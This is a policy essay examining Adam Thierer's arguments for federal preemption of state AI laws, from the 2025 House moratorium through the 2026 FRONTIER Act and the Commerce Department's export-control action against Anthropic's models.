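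The bill made several exceptions. States could still enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to help companies deploy AI or to simplify permits and licences. They could charge reasonable, cost-based fees. They could enforce requirements that treated AI the same as non-AI systems doing a comparable job, which protected most general laws on fraud, discrimination and privacy.

This differed somewhat from what Thierer had proposed a year earlier. The House text left Congress and federal agencies free to write new AI rules, and the exceptions he and Frazier list include none for education, insurance or law enforcement.

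The exception for general laws was also unclear. Frazier and Thierer suggested that a state worried about AI discrimination in lending could strengthen its discrimination law for all automated decision-making systems used in lending. But the bill listed automated decision systems among the things states could not regulate, so a court might have blocked such a law unless it also covered comparable systems outside the bill's definitions. Frazier and Thierer acknowledged that terms such as "regulating" and "comparable functions" could lead to litigation.

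Thierer endorsed the moratorium in testimony to a House subcommittee on 21 May, the day before the House vote. In *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, he argued that American companies risked being squeezed between a "Brussels Effect" of European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of state mandates. He asked members to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room facing hundreds of different definitions, compliance requirements and liability threats. He rejected the charge that consumers would lose protection, saying that existing laws would still apply and states could pass new technology-neutral ones. Congress could also act on specific harms, as it had just done with the TAKE IT DOWN Act on non-consensual deepfakes, which the House passed 409 to 2.

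His main figure was that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in less than five months. These were proposals, a few of them federal, not laws that companies had to obey. Perault and Ramaswamy counted a little over 100 state AI laws for all of 2024. Thierer did not make this distinction the month after he cited the figure, when he wrote of a patchwork of over 1,000 AI-related "laws".

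### The Byrd rule and the Senate vote

Supporters put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. However, the Byrd rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget. If the Senate parliamentarian advises that a provision breaks the rule and the presiding officer agrees, keeping it takes 60 votes.

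Frazier and Thierer thought the moratorium was most vulnerable to two of the Byrd rule's tests, which a provision fails if it has no effect on federal spending or revenue, or if that effect is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. The National Conference of State Legislatures argued that the moratorium mainly limited state power. Supporters replied that it was part of a programme with $500 million in AI spending, and that a uniform national market would increase growth and therefore tax revenue. The revenue argument is weak, since almost any deregulation could be put in a budget bill on the same grounds.

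The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, tried to solve the problem by linking the moratorium to federal broadband money for the states. Thierer said this "probably makes it more palatable under the Byrd rule", according to MLex's *US Senate committee pitches AI law moratorium linked to state broadband funding*. He considered the budget process the realistic route to preemption, though not the best one, and wanted Congress to follow up with a federal framework.

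On 30 June 2025 Cruz and Marsha Blackburn announced their compromise. Axios (2025) reported that Blackburn dropped a plan to strike the moratorium from the bill in return for a five-year limit and exemptions. The exemptions covered state laws on unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and people's rights over their name and likeness. Thierer supported the deal the same day in the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, calling even five years "a good start".

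He argued that the exemptions merely clarified what the moratorium already allowed. That is true of a general law on deception, but the new wording could also have protected some child safety laws that the old wording would have blocked. For example, a state rule written specifically for AI chatbots used by children would not have counted as a generally applicable law under the old wording.

To qualify for an exemption, a law also could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The phrase was vague, and critics feared that companies would use it to attack the laws Blackburn wanted to protect. Thierer expected states to exploit the vagueness instead, by disguising AI rules as general laws.

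The deal collapsed when Blackburn withdrew her support. The 99-1 vote that followed probably overstates the opposition, because Cruz and others had supported the measure only days before.

### The narrower plan of September 2025

Thierer testified before the House again on 18 September 2025. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he told a Judiciary subcommittee that Congress could try another moratorium or preempt specific kinds of state law. He made three recommendations in case Congress chose preemption.

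Thierer wanted Congress to start by preempting state regulation of frontier models and the laboratories that build them. He argued that the burden of such rules outweighs any local benefit and that federal officials are better placed to judge the risks. Under his proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, and CAISI, its centre for evaluating AI models, would oversee the safety and security of these models. Congress could give both more authority and money.

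His second recommendation, on algorithmic discrimination, was that Congress stop states from requiring AI audits or impact assessments in advance. In his view, any such requirements should come from the federal government and use existing civil rights standards. States could still punish discriminatory uses of AI afterwards under general laws.

For everything else, NIST and CAISI would run a standing working group with the states to develop common definitions and standards, including for the child safety bills that states were introducing quickly. Thierer noted that state bills defined "high risk" AI differently, and sometimes even AI itself. Shared definitions would remove part of the patchwork without preempting any law, which makes this the least contentious part of his plan.

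Under the plan, states would keep their general laws and could make rules for AI in policing, schools and elections. Thierer also encouraged them to run regulatory "sandboxes", where companies test products under relaxed rules, and to pass right-to-compute laws like Montana's.

Thierer was also willing to consider new federal rules. He told the subcommittee that "light-touch" measures on AI safety could include transparency requirements or tailored liability rules, subject to strict cost-benefit analysis. His emphasis had shifted modestly since 2024, when he wanted to limit new federal mandates as well. A federal transparency law for frontier models could resemble California's SB 53, which he opposes as a state law.

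### How four kinds of state law would fare

Thierer told Congress that distinguishing between developing AI and using it was a helpful way to divide federal from state responsibilities. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that two members of the House published in June 2026, relies on a similar distinction. The table compares the draft with the House moratorium and Thierer's September plan. No court has interpreted any of them, so several results in the table are only probable.

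| State law | House moratorium, May 2025 | Thierer's plan, September 2025 | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety law, such as SB 53 | Falls for ten years | Falls; NIST and CAISI take over | Probably falls for three years; similar federal duties apply |
| Colorado's original AI act | Falls; ordinary discrimination law survives | Impact assessments fall; ordinary discrimination law survives | Duties on companies using AI probably survive; some duties on developers may fall |
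| Ban on AI therapy | Probably falls, unless it treats comparable non-AI systems alike | Unclear; it restricts use, but in advance | Probably survives as a rule on use |
| General privacy law | Survives, apart from requirements aimed only at AI | Survives, but any AI impact assessments fall | Survives |

Colorado's act exposes a problem with Thierer's distinction between regulating AI development and regulating its use. The act required deployers to conduct impact assessments, which Colorado should have been free to do if states may regulate use. But Thierer would preempt that requirement because it imposes duties before anyone has shown harm. His plan therefore depends less on whether a rule concerns development or use than on whether it applies before or after harm.

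The therapy ban raises the same difficulty. It regulates what a company may offer patients rather than how anyone builds a model, but it also forbids the service before a particular patient has been hurt. Thierer's testimony does not discuss such bans. Under the House moratorium, a state might instead have relied on an older law requiring every therapist to hold a licence, if a court agreed that the law applied to software.

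The draft act follows the distinction more literally. It defines development as what a developer does or directs before deployment, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Some laws are still hard to classify. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a chatbot law probably survives if it governs how companies offer the product, but may not if it requires them to train or test the model differently before release.

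### The executive order and the White House framework

Republicans in Congress revived the idea in November 2025, circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" the same month, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, and then acted without Congress.

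Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, the same kind of leverage the Senate committee had tried. In September, Thierer had suggested a milder role for the executive branch, in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission might investigate state AI laws that harmed competition and could give rise to a dormant Commerce Clause case.

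An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, raised this objection within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The administration can sue, but its challenge to Colorado's act produced no ruling.

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Butler's group said it offered little protection. Thierer told MLex, in *Chilly reception from Democrats signals challenges for Trump’s US AI framework*, that Democratic opposition to preemption could make a federal bill very hard to pass, but that the White House might make progress if it found a "small handful" of sympathetic Democrats.

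Thierer does not support every national framework, and he does not consider a burdensome federal rulebook an improvement on the patchwork of state laws. He said Congress should entirely reject Blackburn's rival draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* quotes his objections to the draft's "countless new mandates", its open-ended liability and what he saw as its openness to nationalising AI laboratories.

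### The Great American AI Act and its successor

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the bipartisan bill that Thierer had thought possible, the 269-page Great American AI Act. It would have barred state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. It would have left in place generally applicable state laws and state rules on what happens after a model is deployed.

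Like Thierer's September plan, the draft moved frontier safety to the federal government and gave CAISI a central role. In place of the state laws, it would have required large frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire outside organisations, licensed by CAISI, to audit them every six months. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), state attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal rules, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". The audit and transparency duties, like the preemption, would have expired after three years.

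The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the frontier part and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. The act replaces the ban on regulating development with a narrower one. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, states could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risks. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois frontier measures as targets. States could still regulate companies that deploy AI, pass laws protecting minors and set rules for their own purchases.

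The new bill is narrower but would last longer. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in a statement from the group that the bill's preemption has no end date and would take effect immediately, while the private auditors it relies on would take years to establish. In the meantime, neither state law nor the auditors would cover some of the risk. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom the sponsors quote in Capitol Releases, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", despite some flaws.

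The House referred the bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and it had not become law by early December 2026. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline calling for "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. California could then keep or pass stricter rules for frontier models, whereas Thierer's September plan would have preempted all state rules on those models.

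Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January. That improves the prospects for a federal floor, but the administration wants light regulation, and Londono expects the threat of a veto to limit what the new Congress can pass.

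## How well does his case against state AI laws hold up?

Thierer has made much the same case since 2024 for each form of preemption he has sought. He argues that states are imposing too many conflicting rules on AI companies, that small firms will suffer most, that older laws already deal with the harm, and that history and the Constitution favour national rules. He also expects the federal government to regulate more lightly than California or New York, but that has been harder to believe since June 2026.

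### Counting the patchwork

Frazier and Thierer (2025) calculated in *1,000 AI Bills* that legislators were introducing almost eight AI bills a day, though they acknowledged that not all would pass. In *Debunking The Deregulators*, written for the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, Winters and Weiland (2025) used a Vanderbilt University database of 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025. They found that 219 had become law by 11 August.

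Winters and Weiland were responding to Thierer's warning that California and New York would now take the lead in national AI policy. They found that 136 of the 219 laws (62 per cent) came from states that Donald Trump won in 2024, and that California ranked only 12th. But Trump won 31 of the 50 states, also 62 per cent, so those states passed about their share of the laws. The count also ended before California enacted SB 53 and New York enacted the RAISE Act, the kind of law Thierer had in mind.

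Other counts for 2025 are lower. Frazier and Thierer themselves put the number of laws passed at more than 180 in an early 2026 article on the R Street Institute's website. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) gives 159, a count from a technology policy centre at New York University. The Institute for Family Studies memo *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) cites 136, from the tracking service MultiState.

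| State AI laws, 2025 | Where the figure appears | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 219 | Winters and Weiland | Everything in Vanderbilt's AI database that had become law by 11 August |
| More than 180 | R Street Institute | AI-related laws, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures |
| 159 | Babwah Brennen | AI laws, with data centre laws counted separately |
| 136 | Hayden | AI-related laws, from MultiState |
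| 26 | Hayden | The part of MultiState's 136 that directly regulates AI companies |
| 6 | Winters and Weiland | Laws that apply to private organisations across industries, from a privacy professionals' tracker updated in July |

The totals differ mainly because the compilers define "AI law" differently. Hayden's own collection of 276 laws from 2023 to 2025 includes 43 budget laws, some of which pay for AI to forecast wildfires or control invasive species. These budget laws create no compliance work for companies. The count of six is too low because it leaves out rules for a single industry or use, such as a law on AI in hiring, which would affect a company that sells hiring software. MultiState's 26 is probably the most useful figure for judging Thierer's claim, because it covers laws that require something of AI companies.

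Across all three years, Hayden found only 33 laws with rules specifically for developers or deployers, in 12 states. If MultiState's count for 2025 is roughly comparable, most of those laws were less than a year old, so Thierer could fairly say that the patchwork was small but growing. It grew a little more slowly in 2026, when Babwah Brennen counted 109 new AI laws in 29 states by 1 July, compared with 121 in 39 states by the same date in 2025.

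Thierer also replies that one large state can set the rule for everyone, a point that doesn't depend on totals. Frazier and Thierer's *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, an opinion piece from late 2025, warns that "big blues" will impose their will on the nation. The two later pointed out that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had boasted that the RAISE Act set the "national standard". There is some evidence of such influence. Fourteen states passed laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026, and Babwah Brennen reports that most built on the laws California and New York had passed the year before. However, Republicans controlled eight of the fourteen states, and their legislators chose to copy those laws, often adding stricter age checks.

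This reply is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about a patchwork. If every company follows California's rule nationwide, there is only one rule to follow, and the objection is that Californians wrote it. Thierer could answer that different states may be strictest on different points. A frontier developer might have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and also hire the outside auditor that Illinois legislators want. That would add to the developer's burden, but much less than fifty conflicting sets of rules would.

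*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), suggests that Congress should preempt a single state's law if it is unusual, badly designed and likely to become the national standard. Vermont's 2014 law requiring labels on genetically modified food met that test. Most experts saw no added risk in such food, and about half the states were considering similar measures. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker federal rule that replaced it. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins thought Colorado's AI act arguably met the first two conditions but not the third, since no other state had followed. Colorado later replaced the act.

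### What compliance costs

The *Blue States* piece also contains Frazier and Thierer's most striking figures, citing an "independent analysis" of Colorado's original act that forecast more than 30,000 lost jobs and $5.5 billion in lost output in the technology sector alone. *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025) is the source of these figures. It is a report for the Common Sense Institute, which was founded by business and community leaders and describes itself as a leading voice for free enterprise.

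Young and colleagues based their estimates on Europe's experience after the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, took effect in 2018. An earlier study had found that venture capital deals there fell by at least 17 per cent and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 per cent, compared with the United States. Young and colleagues expected growth in Colorado's economy to bring $292 million in venture investment in 2026. A 17 per cent cut would remove about $50 million of that, and they used an economic model to estimate that this would mean 328 fewer jobs in 2030. For a 39.6 per cent cut, which they considered more likely, they estimated 764 fewer jobs and $143 million less GDP.

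The report gets from 764 jobs to 30,359 by assuming that a cut of about 40 per cent would apply to the growth of Colorado's whole technology sector, which produces a fifth of the state's GDP. A fall in the size of European venture deals under a privacy law is very weak evidence for that assumption. The report says losses "could reach" the higher figure, but Frazier and Thierer call it a forecast. The "lost" jobs are also jobs that would never be added, not layoffs.

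The same report gives a larger estimate, of roughly 40,000 jobs lost in 2030 across six industries, including health care and finance, that would use AI for important decisions. This estimate assumes the act would raise those industries' production costs by 1 per cent. Young and colleagues chose that figure to show the effect of a small increase, so it is not a measurement of the act's cost. They also mostly leave out effects on consumers, including any benefit to people whom biased software would otherwise have turned down. Nobody can check the estimates against actual results, because Colorado replaced the act before it took effect.

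Frazier and Thierer also claim that a simple change to a startup's privacy policy may cost upwards of $6,000 in legal fees. Their article doesn't say who produced this figure, and it concerns privacy policies rather than AI. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, has published figures that better support their argument. Its paper *The newest attempt at a federal privacy framework* puts the cost of each additional state privacy law at $15,000 to $60,000 or more, and the monthly spending of an average startup with early venture funding at about $55,000. At that rate, $6,000 is a little over three days' spending, but a few new state laws could cost as much as the startup spends in several months. AI laws might not cost the same, particularly the frontier laws, which apply to large developers.

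Some state legislators and the AI researcher Gary Marcus replied to Frazier and Thierer in May 2025 in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* (Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues). They complained that Frazier and Thierer had not even tried to estimate the cost of regulation, which they thought would be trivial for trillion-dollar companies. This is a good answer to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had told the Senate that he could hardly imagine complying with fifty sets of rules, but it doesn't address the cost to a company with ten employees. Frazier and Thierer's argument about small firms is strongest where states use vague terms such as "reasonable care" and "high-risk" and define them differently, because a startup must then pay lawyers to find out whether a law applies to it.

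In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) takes a position between the two sides. He considers overregulation by states a legitimate worry but a speculative one, because the AI laws in force when he wrote placed no significant burden on developers or deployers. He compares this worry to fears of catastrophe from future AI systems, which are also speculative. The comparison is a problem for Thierer's argument, since he dismissed SB 1047 for addressing "hypothetical harms" but wants Congress to act against hypothetical costs. Bullock acknowledges that bad rules can be hard to remove once companies and officials have adapted to them, which is a reason to act early, but safety advocates make the same argument about dangerous AI.

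### What existing law misses

Thierer argues that fraud, discrimination and consumer protection laws already forbid most AI harms. Much of the state legislation supports this claim. Hayden reports that many AI consumer protection laws merely confirm that conduct that was already illegal remains so when someone uses AI. If so, those laws may be unnecessary, but they are also unlikely to do severe damage.

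Other state laws fill gaps in existing law. Utah and California stop companies from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own, and California requires safeguards to keep companion chatbots from encouraging suicide. A general law on deception or negligence might cover such cases, but only after a family had sued and a court had decided how the old law applied. Frazier and Thierer acknowledge in *1,000 AI Bills* that AI has often amplified and accelerated familiar harms, and they mention a lawsuit over a young user's suicide. They still conclude that existing remedies should come first.

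Discrimination is a harder case for Thierer because an ally has pointed to a gap in existing law. Reason Foundation's *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers* objects that Colorado's original act went well beyond existing law, since most discrimination cases in the state require proof of intent. If that is right, existing law does not cover many of the people whom a ranking tool rejects because of unintended bias. Opponents of the act cannot argue both that the law already covers such bias and that it should not. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that discrimination claims mainly target the employer or landlord, while the company that supplied the software is harder to sue.

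Existing law offers even less protection against catastrophic risks. Lawsuits come too late, and general negligence law doesn't require a developer to report a near-disaster to the government. Thierer seems to accept part of this, since he and Frazier ask Congress in their 2026 article to let CAISI set guidelines similar to California's and New York's. So for frontier models, he is relying on a federal law that Congress has not passed.

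Preemption would also require someone to decide which laws are generally applicable and therefore survive. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, from the institute where Bullock works, found little case law that would help and predicts that different courts will reach different conclusions. For example, Utah's rule on autonomous AI keeps ordinary liability law working when a company uses AI, but the rule applies only to AI, so a company could argue that a moratorium blocks it. Thierer's approach is meant to give businesses certainty, but they might spend the first years of a moratorium in court over which laws it covers.

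### Precedents and pigs

Thierer usually cites the internet policy of the 1990s as his precedent. The history of other technologies also supports national rules, but usually ones that impose real requirements. Fu and Phillips-Robins looked at cases including aviation, food labels, car emissions and nuclear power, and found that when Congress overrode state laws, it typically replaced them with federal rules. In the late 1980s, for example, food manufacturers facing many different state labelling bills asked Congress for preemption. They got it, along with tough federal rules that states could enforce but not change.

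Car emissions rules followed a similar course. California set the first limits in the early 1960s, and manufacturers argued that California was a special case. They asked for national standards only when New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own limits. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules but let California seek permission to keep stricter ones, and the industry adapted to two standards. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the best time to preempt is after conflicting laws have begun to multiply but before they become entrenched. In September 2025 they did not think AI had reached that point, though they considered the development of large models the strongest case for federal rules.

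Bullock points out that Congress has sometimes preempted state laws to deregulate. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" while cutting federal rules on the same subjects. But it left in place state laws on liability for damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilots' licences. The tax moratorium of 1998 was similarly narrow. The House's AI moratorium, by contrast, would have covered nearly every state law aimed at a technology that legislators barely understood. Bullock compares it to a ban on state electricity laws when the technology was new, which would have left federal officials to license electricians and decide which towns should bury their power lines.

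Gonzalez and colleagues call Frazier and Thierer's comparison a false choice, since the real alternative to state laws was almost no law rather than a coherent federal one. Frazier and Thierer more or less confirmed this in *1,000 AI Bills* when they described the details of any new federal rules as secondary to removing the states' powers. Thierer's more recent proposals fit the precedents better. In March 2026 he wrote in the R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* that preemption would mostly affect frontier models and would probably leave many other state laws untouched.

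If Congress does nothing, Thierer's remaining hope is the dormant Commerce Clause, and the main obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the 2023 decision that upheld California's rules on pork. In their 2026 article, Frazier and Thierer argue that AI is different because a farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for the rest of the country, but even the richest laboratory cannot afford to train a separate large model for each state. A change made to satisfy one state may also alter the model's answers everywhere. They prefer the comparison with *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), in which the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot trucks because it obstructed a national transport network.

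Their argument would be persuasive against a state law that required companies to train a model a certain way, but few state laws do that. SB 53 requires developers to publish documents and report incidents, and a developer can do both for California without changing the model's answers in Ohio. A company can also show a warning or block a feature for users in one state, much as a farmer can keep separate pigs for California. Truckers had no such choice in *Kassel*, since they had to go around Iowa or use different trucks. All nine justices in *Ross* also rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because it has large effects elsewhere. A court might still strike down a particular AI law whose burdens clearly outweighed its benefits, but Thierer would need Congress to enact the general rule he wants, because the Constitution doesn't contain one.

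### Is Washington friendlier to innovation?

Congress could also make things worse from Thierer's point of view. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the bill as a way to end the patchwork of state laws with federal protections "instead of pushing AI amnesty". Thierer called it a European-style, "regulate-first" plan that would give China the lead, and thought parts of it threatened free speech and privacy.

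He had also accused the 291-page bill of flirting with nationalisation. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), which is also critical of the bill, it tells the Energy Department to study nationalising AI laboratories. Ordering a study falls well short of nationalising them, though a company might reasonably object to being studied for that purpose. Hayden praises the bill because it would let states pass stronger protections for children and consumers. Thierer thinks this makes the bill worse, because companies would have to follow state rules as well as a demanding federal rulebook.

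Three months later the executive branch went further without any new law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that, according to Anthropic, officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that other models already on sale posed the same risk.

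The department used export control law, which normally governs transfers of sensitive technology abroad. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use unprecedented. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. A Commerce official later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Under the terms quoted in Rinehart's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for releasing future models. Rinehart, who like Thierer favours light regulation, calls the result an "ad hoc licensing regime".

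Thierer condemned the order within days, although he had little sympathy for Anthropic. Chilson and Thierer (2026), in *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, accused the company of whipping up panic about frontier models and suspected that it might welcome the precedent for licensing. But they called the order worse than the formal licensing they had always opposed. They argued that a drug regulator at least follows a known procedure, whereas the order was like officials suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk without explaining why. They predicted that laboratories would delay new models for fear of the same treatment. They asked Congress for a frontier safety law with clear standards, transparent procedures and civilian control.

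This was consistent of him, but it weakens his case for moving frontier policy to Washington. The frontier laws in California and New York rely on published plans, incident reports and fines, whereas a federal official used a letter sent on a Friday afternoon to take two products away from everyone who used them. A company may be able to avoid a state whose rules it dislikes, at some cost, but it cannot avoid the federal government. Fu and Phillips-Robins warned in 2025 that a single national regulator could become a bottleneck, as critics say the drug and nuclear power agencies have. Thierer's allies share this concern. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump’s AI plan clears the field — then occupies it* argues that limits on federal power matter as much as preemption.

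Thierer can answer that preemption had nothing to do with the June order, since the Commerce Department already had its export powers and state AI laws did not protect Anthropic from them. Repealing those laws would at least leave companies with only one government to worry about. This is a fair defence of preemption, but to make it Thierer would have to give up the claim that federal control is friendlier to innovation. Whether it is friendlier would depend on who holds office and what the statute lets them do. CAISI, which Thierer wants to oversee frontier models, is part of the Commerce Department. Unless Congress also limited the department's export powers over AI models, his plan would leave frontier developers answering to the same department that sent the June letter, with no state rules to fall back on if the department did too little.
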